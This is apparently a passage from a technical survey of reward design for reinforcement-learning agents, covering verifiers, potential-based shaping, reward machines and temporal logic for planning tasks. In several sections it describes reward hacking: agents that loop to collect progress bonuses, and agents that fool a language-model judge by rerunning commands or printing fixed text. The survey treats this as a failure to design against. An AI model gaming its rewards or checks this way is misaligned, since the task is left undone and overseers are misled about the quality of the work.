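The gate determines which plans are feasible, but the score also needs weights that set how much a well-paced day counts relative to a famous landmark. Qu and colleagues asked 203 professional travel planners to compare 1,468 pairs of feasible itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. They searched for the 13 weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. Sensible daily schedules and short distances between attractions each got a weight of 0.7, while famous landmarks got 0.1.

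With these weights, the score was only a rough guide to the experts' preferences. It matched their choice on 60.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The experts agreed with each other only 71.7% of the time, so some of the score's disagreement with them reflects differences in taste. The best language model tested, when asked which of two plans was better, matched the experts' choice 60.1% of the time.

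### Rules or a language model as the verifier

Some checks are hard to write as rules. In Qu and colleagues' records of more than 300,000 real requests, only 22.4% of users ticked the detailed options that resemble TravelPlanner's constraints, while 39.3% gave just a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. The full TripScore evaluation therefore uses a language model to judge whether a plan covers the main landmarks, has enough variety and meets a free-form request.

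For training, however, Qu and colleagues removed those judgments and kept only the rules. They argue that an agent could learn to exploit a language model's weaknesses, whereas rules are deterministic and easy to verify. Rules are also faster. They applied GRPO to a model that had already been trained to imitate feasible plans from GPT-5.4. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, scored with the full evaluation. The last two columns give experts' comparisons of its feasible plans with those from GPT-5.4.

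| Qwen3-14B | Score, simple requests | Score, free-form requests | Experts preferred GPT-5.4, simple | Experts preferred GPT-5.4, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.72 | −0.24 | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| After imitation | 1.70 | 1.89 | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 1.87 | 2.20 | 47.7% | 51.3% |

Training on rules alone also produced plans that experts judged better, even for free-form requests. But most of the gain came from imitation, and all the figures come from a single training run. Trip.com also tested the final model on live users, who accepted 16.1% of its itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced. That test measured the whole system, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

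The rules alone are a poor way to evaluate free-form requests. When Qu and colleagues ranked the competing systems by rules only, the ranking had almost no correlation with the one from the full evaluation (−0.07, where 1 means the same order). When they left out the rules on quality and kept the language model's judgments, the correlation was 0.88.

In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the language model DeepSeek-R1 to score itineraries from an agent that plans trips for business customers of the Chinese transport company DiDi. They argue that travel planning is open-ended and has no right answer to check against, so they have the model judge each itinerary using criteria written by people. The model first judges whether the whole itinerary is feasible in time and space and does what the user asked. If not, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the model compares the itinerary with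 what each tool returned, such as train times and hotel prices, and gives a reward of 1 only if everything matches. The first check also saves money, because the model can skip the detailed comparison for plans that fail it.

On 200 itineraries, this verifier agreed with human graders 82% of the time. After rechecking the disagreements, Ning and colleagues put its accuracy at 89% and the human graders' at 93%. They don't say how many of its errors were false positives, which an agent could learn to exploit.

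Human graders passed 38% of the itineraries from an untrained Qwen3-32B, 66% after imitation and 82% after reinforcement learning. These are the most useful test results, because the verifier that supplied the reward also graded most of the others. Ning and colleagues report that 82.6% of itineraries in live use met all seven of their criteria. But only 76.6% met the personal requirements criterion, so the first figure can't be right unless they applied that criterion to only some of the itineraries.

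Neither company tried the other's kind of verifier on its own task, so these results don't show which is better, but they do suggest how to divide the work between them. When Ning and colleagues trained an 8B model without the comparison against tool results, the share of itineraries that human graders passed fell from 70% to 58%. Dropping the feasibility check instead lowered it only to 66%. Rules can do most of the comparison with known facts, and Qu and colleagues' format rules already check names and times against the supplied data. This is easier for them because their agent receives all the data in advance and must answer in a fixed structure.

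A language model is harder to replace when the check depends on what the user meant. Qu and colleagues tested a system that translates requests into strict constraints for a conventional solver. One user planning a trip to Beijing had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The system required Thursday's attractions to come from a list containing only a place called "Rest", and the solver reported that no valid plan existed.

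## Giving partial credit for progress

Constraint scores give partial credit for a finished document. A reward can also give credit earlier, each time a step brings the agent closer to its goal. This matters most in long tasks. If the office assistant gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, it will complete 53% of six-step tasks but only 4% of thirty-step tasks.

If the only reward comes at the end, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO. The expected share of such groups is (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of attempts per group. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that groups of eight fail completely 66% of the time when p is 5%, and 92% of the time when p is 1%. A group of eight with one success is only slightly more useful, because all seven failures get the same negative advantage,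 whether they went wrong at the last step or achieved nothing.

Intermediate rewards can help on one task and hurt on another. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 3,000 attempts, agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents with hand-written intermediate rewards succeeded every time. But in a puzzle that only requires finding a way through four rooms, intermediate rewards cut success from 27.2% to 17.7%.

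### Earning more by going in circles

An obvious way to reward progress is to give a bonus for each errand the assistant finishes, but the assistant can then collect the bonus repeatedly by undoing and redoing the same errand. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever an errand goes from unfinished to finished, and 5 more when all three are done. The usual six-step plan earns 8 points. Canceling the room booking makes that errand unfinished again, so rebooking the room earns another point. If the assistant is allowed 30 steps, it can book the room, cancel and rebook it 14 times, and earn 15 points without sending the letter or paying the invoice.

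A bigger final bonus gets the assistant to complete the task but doesn't prevent pointless cancellations. If finishing everything is worth 100 points instead of 5, the six-step plan earns 103, but the assistant can earn 115 by cancelling and rebooking the room 12 times before it does the other two errands.

Agents have found such loops in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards a goal but not penalising it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Wang, Tang and colleagues used a language model to write a reward for the key-and-door puzzle, which included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5%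 of the time. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a soccer robot that earns points for touching the ball.

Klassen gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. The rider loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, the rider earns a net 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It can then go forward and back forever, gaining 1 point each time.

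These loops increase the agent's reward because it keeps its credit for progress after losing the progress. If cancelling a booking took away the point earned for making it, the assistant would gain nothing by repeatedly booking and cancelling.

### Rewarding the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns an extra reward of

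F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that training uses. Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step forward, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens on every trajectory. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its extra return is

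[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, the extra return is −φ(s₀). Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so the extra return is the same for every attempt and doesn't change which policy is best.

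The proof that Klassen presents works one state at a time. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by φ(s). Since all the actions lose the same amount, the best one is still the best. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. A designer who wants it to depend on past events has to include a record of them in the state.
- The shaping formula uses the correct γ. If γ is 0.99 and the designer rewards the plain difference φ(s′) − φ(s), booking a room and then cancelling it earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points, so a small loop remains.
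- Episodes end in a state with potential 0, or they go on forever with discounting and a bounded potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a designer who learns the potential from data must impose the zero explicitly, because learning won't guarantee it.
- If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state.

Potential-based shaping is the only kind of change that is always safe, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other added reward could make a worse policy optimal, and that ruling this out requires knowing more about the task.

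### What the theorem leaves open

Training runs have step limits, so an attempt can stop in any state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the return then depends on the potential of the last state, which can change the best policy. The standard fix is to set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, so the last step cancels all the credit given earlier.

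This remedy restores the guarantee but removes the partial credit. The table compares five rewards for the errands, without discounting. Each gives 5 points for finishing all three errands, and φ is the number currently finished.

| The assistant… | End reward only | +1 for every completion | +1 for the first completion of each errand | Change in φ | Change in φ, with φ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
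| finishes all three errands | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| finishes two and stops | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| books the room, then cancels and rebooks it 14 times | 0 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| books the room, then cancels it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same as the first. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the general point that if the only original reward is for reaching the goal, all attempts that miss it get the same return. For GRPO with one score per attempt, shaping that satisfies the theorem has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every attempt in a group.

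Shaping can still help a method that gives credit to individual actions. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The potential is therefore a first guess, which saves the agent a lot of exploration if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad.

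The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. Suppose each step of the errands carries a 1-point penalty and φ is minus the number of steps still needed. A useful step then earns −1 + 1 = 0, a useless one earns −1, and cancelling the booking earns −2. An agent can therefore pick good actions from the immediate reward alone, and all 90 valid orders earn 0 at every step. Designers can rarely count the remaining steps exactly, so they estimate. In one of Klassen's examples, moves across a grid succeed 80% of the time, so the estimated number of steps is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

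The theorem does not cover how much time shaping saves. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, although its results depended less on the size of the shaping rewards than those of ordinary shaping did.

The theorem also doesn't determine which imperfect policy training will produce. Under its conditions, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. But training usually stops well short of the best policy, and two potentials that satisfy the theorem can leave the agent behaving differently at that point.

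### Keeping credit for unfinished work

Hu and colleagues give up the guarantee on purpose. Their agents work in a computer terminal on tasks such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. A program creates the correct data first and then corrupts it to make the task, so the correct result of every stage is known. After each of the agent's turns, a scorer compares the files with those results and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

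R = (1 if the attempt passes) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

The agent receives the second part in increments, as changes in Φ, and loses credit if it destroys finished work. The total depends only on the final files, so two attempts that reach the same result in a different order get the same credit. A stage cannot score higher than the stages it depends on, so a summary built from unrepaired data scores low. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues check that 14 attempts to game its scorer all get 0.

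A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success. But a policy that always reaches Φ = 0.95 and never passes still averages about 0.24, more than a policy that passes less than 19% of the time and earns nothing otherwise. With Planner-R1's dense weights, the comparable threshold was 57.5%, so this reward is less likely to give the worse policy a higher average.

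The table shows their comparison for a 9-billion-parameter model on a set of computing and mathematics tasks.

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five tries | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 6% | – |
| End reward only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| End reward, plus Φ after every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |
| End reward, plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |

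Training with the end reward alone produced no measurable improvement. Both progress rewards raised the average score, which includes partial credit, but there is little evidence that they helped the model finish more tasks. The published percentages imply a test of 18 tasks, so the rise from 6% to 11% is one more finished task.

The third row shows a subtler version of the loop problem. When the agent earns Φ itself after every turn, it is rewarded repeatedly for being in a good state, whether or not it makes further progress. Hu and colleagues found that this reward led to longer attempts, and that more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted its work.

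### Nine schemes on the same planning problems

In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared eight rewards and one method that learns from preferences. They wanted plans to follow what they call the natural order, in which the plan that satisfies more subgoals is better, with ties going to the shorter plan. They score a plan by the best state it passes through, even if it ends in a worse one.

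They trained small neural networks with Proximal Policy Optimization on problems from nine domains of a 2023 planning competition, with three runs per scheme. In the table, o is the number of subgoals true in a state.

| Scheme | What the agent earns | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based | The terminal reward, plus shaping based on a standard estimate of the remaining cost | 41.6% |
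| Terminal | o in the final state | 40.4% |
| Incremental | The change in o at each step | 39.5% |
| Terminal with step cost | The terminal reward, minus a constant per step | 39.1% |
| Order-preserving | The incremental reward, plus a term that depends on the step number | 38.9% |
| Incremental with step cost | The incremental reward, minus a constant per step | 38.6% |
| Maximum-so-far | Any rise in o above its previous best | 32.6% |
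| Relative | The change in o divided by the current o | 28.1% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | No reward; the network learns from pairs of plans, one marked as better | 23.5% |

The top six schemes are within 3 points of each other. Potential-based shaping has a small lead, mostly from two domains, and does slightly worse than the terminal reward in several others. It also often produced much longer plans in the one domain whose plan lengths the paper plots. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a limited effect in this setting and warn against generalising to other domains. They tested the networks on the training problems, so the results measure how well each scheme helps an agent learn a fixed set of problems.

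Some of the similarities follow from the formulas. Without discounting, the incremental rewards sum to o(final) − o(start), which differs from the terminal reward only by a constant. Under the relative scheme, by contrast, an assistant that has finished two errands loses 1/2 by undoing one and gains 1 by redoing it, so it can earn half a point each time it cancels and rebooks the room.

The order-preserving scheme was meant to produce the natural order exactly. At step t, counting from 0, it adds

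δ/(t + 2) − δ/(t + 1)

to the incremental reward, where δ is smaller than any difference in o between two states. Over n steps these terms telescope to δ/(n + 1) − δ, so without discounting the total is

o(final) − o(start) − δ + δ/(n + 1)

The last term is larger for shorter plans, but it is less than δ, so it can never outweigh a difference in subgoals. With δ = 0.5, finishing all three errands earns 2.57 in six steps and 2.56 in eight, while finishing only two in four steps earns 1.60.

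This ranks plans by their final state and then by length. It matches the natural order only if each plan ends at its best state. Suppose one assistant finds a room, books it and then cancels the booking, while another finds a room and stops. The first plan ranks higher in the natural order because it satisfied a subgoal at some point, but it earns −0.375 while the second earns −0.25.

The scheme's ranking is better for an office assistant. A planning program can discard the steps after the best state before anyone carries out the plan, but an assistant can't discard a step it has already taken, such as cancelling a booking. The scheme still solved slightly fewer problems than the plain incremental reward. Shuhailo and colleagues attribute its failures to steps that bring no improvement. But the sum doesn't require every step to bring an improvement, so a likelier explanation is that ranking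 finished plans correctly doesn't make good plans easier to find.

### Paying for each subgoal once

Another way to stop loops is to reward each subgoal only the first time the model meets it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ERA*, which trains a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to control simulated robots. For household tasks, the model earns 4 points for completing the task and 1 point the first time it meets each condition in the task's formal goal. It loses 0.5 points for each action the simulator can't carry out.

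Cancelling and rebooking a room would earn nothing under this rule. But the agent keeps the point for a subgoal it later undoes, as the table of errands showed. The maximum-so-far scheme in the planning study has the same weakness, and the share of problems solved was 7 percentage points lower with it than with the incremental reward, which takes credit back. About two-thirds of that gap came from a single domain, so the weakness may matter only in some kinds of task.

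Chen and colleagues advise making the success reward larger than everything else an attempt can accumulate, but their penalties can still leave a successful attempt with a lower score than a failed one. In a task with three subgoals, an attempt that succeeds after 11 impossible actions earns 4 for success and 3 for the subgoals but loses 5.5 in penalties, for a total of 1.5. An attempt that meets only two subgoals but makes no mistakes earns 2.

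They tested each part of the reward on tasks of a kind that the model had not seen in training:

| Reward | Household tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 46% | 41.7% |
| Success and subgoals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

For household tasks, the behaviour part penalises impossible actions. For the robot arm, it rewards accurate descriptions of the scene and penalises poor ones.

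The model completed 47% of the household tasks before reinforcement learning, so training on success alone brought no improvement. The subgoal bonus and the penalty added three points and one point separately, but 14 points together. The test has only 100 tasks, so the separate gains could easily be chance. The combined gain is more convincing, although the results have no margins of error. The extra rewards made little difference for the robot arm. Chen and colleagues think this is because its tasks are shorter, which makes it easier to work out from the final result which actions helped.

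### Penalties for looking busy

A program can easily check the conditions in a formal goal, but it is harder to tell whether a stage of open-ended work, such as fixing software, is complete. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan for each problem, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Another language model translates the plan into formal conditions for each stage. A stage scores +1 if the agent's work meets its conditions and −1 if not. Programs check some of the conditions, but a language model has to judge the rest.

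An agent can fool that judge by going through the motions. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything. To prevent this, Wang, Friedland and colleagues added six checks that can only lower the reward. They penalise the following behaviour:

- running the same command three or more times in a row
- commands that do nothing or only wait
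- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that take no action
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed

An agent can't earn anything from these checks, so they don't give it a new score to inflate.

A step's reward combines the final outcome (+1 or −1) with the stage score, which has a weight of 0.5 in successful attempts and 0.2 in failed ones. If a check flags the step, its reward is capped at −1. In an approved stage, a flag therefore lowers the step's reward from 1.5 to −1 in a successful attempt and from −0.8 to −1 in a failed one. Stage scores and penalties apply only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% pass. Otherwise, training uses the outcome alone.

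To test the checks, Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them, and measured how many of 500 real software problems it could fix. The untrained model fixed 44.0%. Training with stage scores but no checks raised this to 49.4%, and adding the checks raised it to 56.0%, or 33 more problems. The model trained without the checks repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with them. Many of these calls only printed text or reread the same files.

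With the checks in place, such behaviour almost disappeared, but that result covers only the tricks on the list. The language model's verdicts can still be wrong. An audit of 5,912 stage scores, done mostly by another language model, judged 4.8% of them wrong. The checks can also penalise sensible work. For example, an assistant would lose reward for waiting a minute for a slow payment to go through before confirming it.

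## Rewarding every permitted order of steps

A count of finished errands goes up by one when the assistant pays the invoice, whether or not it has read the invoice first. If it pays first, the payment happens to be correct, and it then reads the invoice, the calendar, mailbox and payment system end up the same as if it had read the invoice first. A reward based only on the current state must therefore give both runs the same score.

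A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a non-Markovian reward. An agent on a 12 × 9 grid earns 1 point for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. When it arrives at the office, its position doesn't show whether it has been to the coffee machine.

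The remedy is to record past steps in the state. The PDDL model of the errands does this with the fact "invoice read", which stays true once the assistant has read the invoice. Office software often keeps no such record, so the verifier has to keep one.

Checks of the final state miss many procedural violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned full marks on τ²-bench. Not all of these violations concerned order. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator.

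### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a compact way to keep the record. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which means that it has a fixed list of states and is in one of them at any time. It has four working parts:

- a set of machine states, including a starting state and usually one or more final states
- a labelling function, which turns each step in the environment into a list of events, such as "invoice read"
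- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events
- a reward rule, which gives the payment for that move

In the coffee task, the reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee machine. Reaching the office in u₁ earns 1 point and ends the task, while reaching it in u₀ earns no points and leaves the state unchanged.

The reward is Markovian again if the state includes both the agent's surroundings and the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods work. A language model's context usually contains its earlier tool calls, so the model can often infer the machine's state from them. In that case, the machine is mainly useful to the verifier.

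A reward machine can't count without limit. It could check that the assistant sends exactly three letters, but not that the assistant sends as many letters as it receives, whatever the number, because the machine would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts.

### Two machines for the errands

A machine for the single order A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2 needs seven states, one for each number of completed steps from zero to six. It accepts only that order, just as an exact match does.

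A better machine tracks each errand separately, with one state for each of the 27 combinations of progress. The assistant can start with A1, B1 or C1, and after A1 it can continue with A2, B1 or C1. The machine has 54 such moves between states and accepts all 90 valid orders. The designer only writes three machines with three states each, and a program can combine them.

The designer also has to decide what happens when a step comes at the wrong time. If the machine ignores such steps, the assistant could pay without reading the invoice, then read it, pay again and earn the full reward. A safer machine has a 28th state for failure and moves there if the assistant pays too early or pays twice. But it should ignore a second look at the address book, which does no harm.

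The machine can give the whole reward at the end or part of it on each move. Because the 27-state machine never moves backwards, rewarding each move works like rewarding each subgoal once. Both prevent the agent from collecting extra reward by looping, but rewarding each move doesn't register a cancelled booking unless the designer adds cancellation to the machine's events.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

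Temporal logic expresses the same rules as formulas. F means "at some point", ¬ means "not", and W means that the first condition holds until the second event happens, if it ever does. The errands need six formulas:

F A2, F B2, F C2

¬A2 W A1, ¬B2 W B1, ¬C2 W C1

The last formula means "no payment until the assistant has read the invoice". If the assistant takes each step once, the six formulas together accept exactly the 90 valid orders. A program can translate formulas like these into a reward machine. If the designer forgot the first line, an assistant that did nothing would pass, because it would never pay too early.

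Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used such formulas to train a 4-billion-parameter language model. Each formula has a weight, and the compliance score is the total weight of the satisfied formulas divided by the total weight of all formulas. This score made up half of the GRPO reward. A quarter came from the final answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference run. On 39 tasks with patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and average compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. They did not test the three parts of the reward separately, so the gain can't be credited to the formulas alone.

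Elkoussy and Perez's method of producing the formulas could also bring back false negatives. A program derives each task's formulas, including those for the overall order of tool calls, from one reference run. All seven existing models they tested did worst on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the violations to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should come one after another. But some of the tasks process the items on a list one by one, where another order might work just as well, and the scores don't separate harmless reordering from bad shortcuts.

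### Partial-order plans

A partial-order plan lists the steps and only the ordering constraints that matter. For the errands, it contains the six steps and three constraints: A1 before A2, B1 before B2, and C1 before C2. A linearisation is any full ordering of the steps that respects the constraints, and this plan has 90.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns such constraints into a reward. For a plan with n required steps, the agent earns 1/n for each one it takes after all of that step's prerequisites. Every valid order of the errands scores 1. The plan A1 A2 B1 B2 C2 C1, which pays before reading, scores 5/6 because the payment earns nothing. LCS matching scored this plan above most valid orders.

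A single partial-order plan leaves the order of the steps open but still fixes which steps the agent must take. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) use a crafting game in which an agent can build either an iron bridge, which needs wood, iron and a factory, or a rope bridge, which needs wood, grass and a toolshed. A reward machine built from a plan for one bridge would give no reward for building the other.

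They therefore build the machine from all partial-order plans for the goal:

1. A planning program starts from the goal and looks for a condition that nothing yet satisfies. It adds an action that satisfies the condition, along with any ordering needed to stop one step from undoing another's work. It repeats this until the plan is complete, then goes back and tries every alternative.
2. The program lists all linearisations of all the plans. The bridge has two plans with two linearisations each, so there are four.
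3. Every possible beginning of a linearisation becomes a machine state, and there is one more state for the goal. An event moves the machine forward if the longer history is also the beginning of a linearisation. Otherwise the machine stays where it is.
4. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so the fastest route earns the most.

Staying put is harmless in the game because the agent can't use the factory without the materials, but in an office it would permit the double payment described above.

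Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single partial-order plan. This holds because the wider machine accepts everything the narrower one does. By the same argument, a partial-order plan is at least as good as any of its own linearisations. A partial-order plan can still be worse than a fixed order from a different plan, for example if the rope bridge is much quicker to build than the iron one.

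A second theorem guarantees that the best policy under the machine is also the fastest way to reach the goal in the actual environment, provided that the planning description can express the goal and a fastest policy passes through the events of one of the plans in a permitted order. If the description left out grass, the machine could not reward a rope bridge, and the guarantee would fail wherever a rope bridge was the quickest choice.

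To test the method, they trained agents for 10 million steps on each of 10 maps for three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. In all three tasks, agents trained with all the plans earned more than the pooled results for single partial-order plans, which in turn beat single fixed orders. One map for the third task shows why:

| Machine built from | Steps to finish |
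|---|---|
| All partial-order plans | 60 |
| The plan to collect a gem | 60 |
| The plan to collect gold over a rope bridge | 63 |
| The plan to collect gold over an iron bridge | Never finished |

A designer who had picked the gem plan would have done just as well on this map. The larger machine protects against picking the wrong plan, but agents learned more slowly with it in every task, most noticeably in the one with the most plans. These agents used Q-learning, which here learned a separate value for each action in each combination of map position and machine state. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't learn that way, so the larger machine may not slow its learning.

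### When a correct rule is too coarse to learn from

A rule can accept every good plan and still give the agent too little guidance. Suppose the office assistant must find a free room and then book it, but some free rooms need a manager's approval that it can't get. The rule correctly counts the task as complete only when a room is booked. But it also counts finding a room that needs approval as progress, even though the assistant can't book it.

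*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that repairs such rules. It represents a rule as a graph of stages, each of which requires the agent to reach one region while staying out of others. When the agent does badly at a stage, AutoSpec analyzes the agent's attempts and tries four kinds of repair in turn. The first narrows the target region or enlarges the forbidden one, the second adds a waypoint, and the third narrows the set of starting points. The table shows tests of these three repairs in simulated rooms.

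| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target is a trap | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route is dangerous | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The stage is too long | Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points lead nowhere | Keep only the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

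The fourth repair sends the agent through another stage of the graph when the direct route is blocked. In a larger test with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from near 0% to about 60%. When walls and targets were placed at random, success was about 60% with repairs and 20% without them, and average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the repaired rule also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore can't add false positives, but it can add false negatives, because it may exclude a good region that the agent hasn't learned to reach. It also needs some successes to learn from. With another training method that spread practice across all the stages at once, the agent never completed several stages, and AutoSpec could not repair the rule. Its repairs also rely on geometry, such as drawing a boundary around successful positions,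 so they would need adapting for tool calls.

### The number of states

The table shows how the machines grow as the user adds two-step errands. The last column is for machines built from all partial-order plans, which have a separate state for each distinct history.

| Errands | Valid orders | States for one fixed order | States when tracking each errand | States when tracking each history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
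| 3 | 90 | 7 | 27 | 182 |
| 4 | 2,520 | 9 | 81 | 4,846 |
| 5 | 113,400 | 11 | 243 | 212,612 |

Merging histories that have completed the same steps reduces the last column to the one before it. Even then, ten errands would need 59,049 states. The number of states hardly matters for scoring a finished attempt, since the verifier can run ten three-state machines side by side. It matters much more if the agent has to learn separately in each state, or if a person has to check the combined machine. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the machine for just three kitchen chores because of its size.

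*ARM-FM* (2025) describes a system in which AI models turn a plain-language task description into a reward machine. Someone still has to check that the reward machine matches what the user meant.

### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine is only as reliable as the labels it receives. Parac and colleagues calculate what happens if a sensor detects coffee machines with 99% accuracy, both when one is present and when none is. Only two of the 108 squares on their grid have a coffee machine. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the sensor's alarm is correct with probability

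(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

So about a third of the alarms are false, and each could put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the task. Parac and colleagues' own method keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming every label is right. It learns the machine from noisy records, and agents trained with it did about as well as agents given a hand-written machine.

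Probabilities don't help if the program treats repeated errors as independent. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a mining robot estimates a 30% chance that a square contains gold. If it digs there twice and treats the digs as independent, its estimate rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, although a square without gold will never yield any. Robots trained with this estimate dug in the same place repeatedly. In another test, a simulated car with only a forward-facing camera often reversed through red lights, because it couldn't detect the light and its program didn't account for uncertainty. The rewards in these experiments used the true labels, and only the agents' estimates were wrong. If the rewards had also used the faulty labels, they would have rewarded the mistakes.

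The office assistant's labels come from a log of tool calls, which reliably records that a call happened but not whether it did any good. The ordering reward from Cheng, Liu and colleagues has the same weakness because it identifies a step only by the tool's name. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of their reward and tested each version on the same 100 requests. The table shows the share of turns each version completed correctly before its first failure.

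| Reward | Turns completed |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5% |
| Order of calls only | 37.5% |
| Content of calls only | 32.2% |
| Both | 52.1% |

With the ordering reward alone, the model learned to call the tools in the right order, but only about 52% of its calls during training had the right content. Using both parts of the reward worked much better on the training requests. But on 1,000 requests it had not trained on, the best version improved only from 34.4% to 36.4%.

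A stricter label could count the invoice as read only if the amount the assistant pays appears in what the invoice tool returned. Elkoussy and Perez tested a similar rule for answers to questions about software, requiring every file name, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. When they told the model Gemma-4-31B to answer only from such evidence or refuse, the share of its answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the extra passes were refusals, which contain nothing to check. Similarly, an assistant that never pays the invoice would pass the stricter check, so the reward must also require payment.

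## Ranking valid plans by length, cost and comfort

A rule that accepts every permitted order of the errands gives all 90 the same score, but few rewards are this neutral in practice. Many subtract points for each step, discount late rewards, cap the length of a plan or add points for quality, and each of these ranks some valid plans above others. Sometimes the designer intends the ranking, as with the tie-break for shorter plans in Shuhailo and colleagues' "natural order", but a reward can also rank plans in ways that nobody chose.

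### Discounting and step penalties

The discount factor γ is usually a setting of the training algorithm and not a line in the reward, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose the verifier pays 1 point just after the last step of a successful plan. If the plan has n steps, that point is worth γⁿ at the start. With γ = 0.95, compare two ways of doing a task:

- A 20-step plan that always succeeds is worth 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358.
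- A 5-step plan that succeeds half the time is worth 0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.387.

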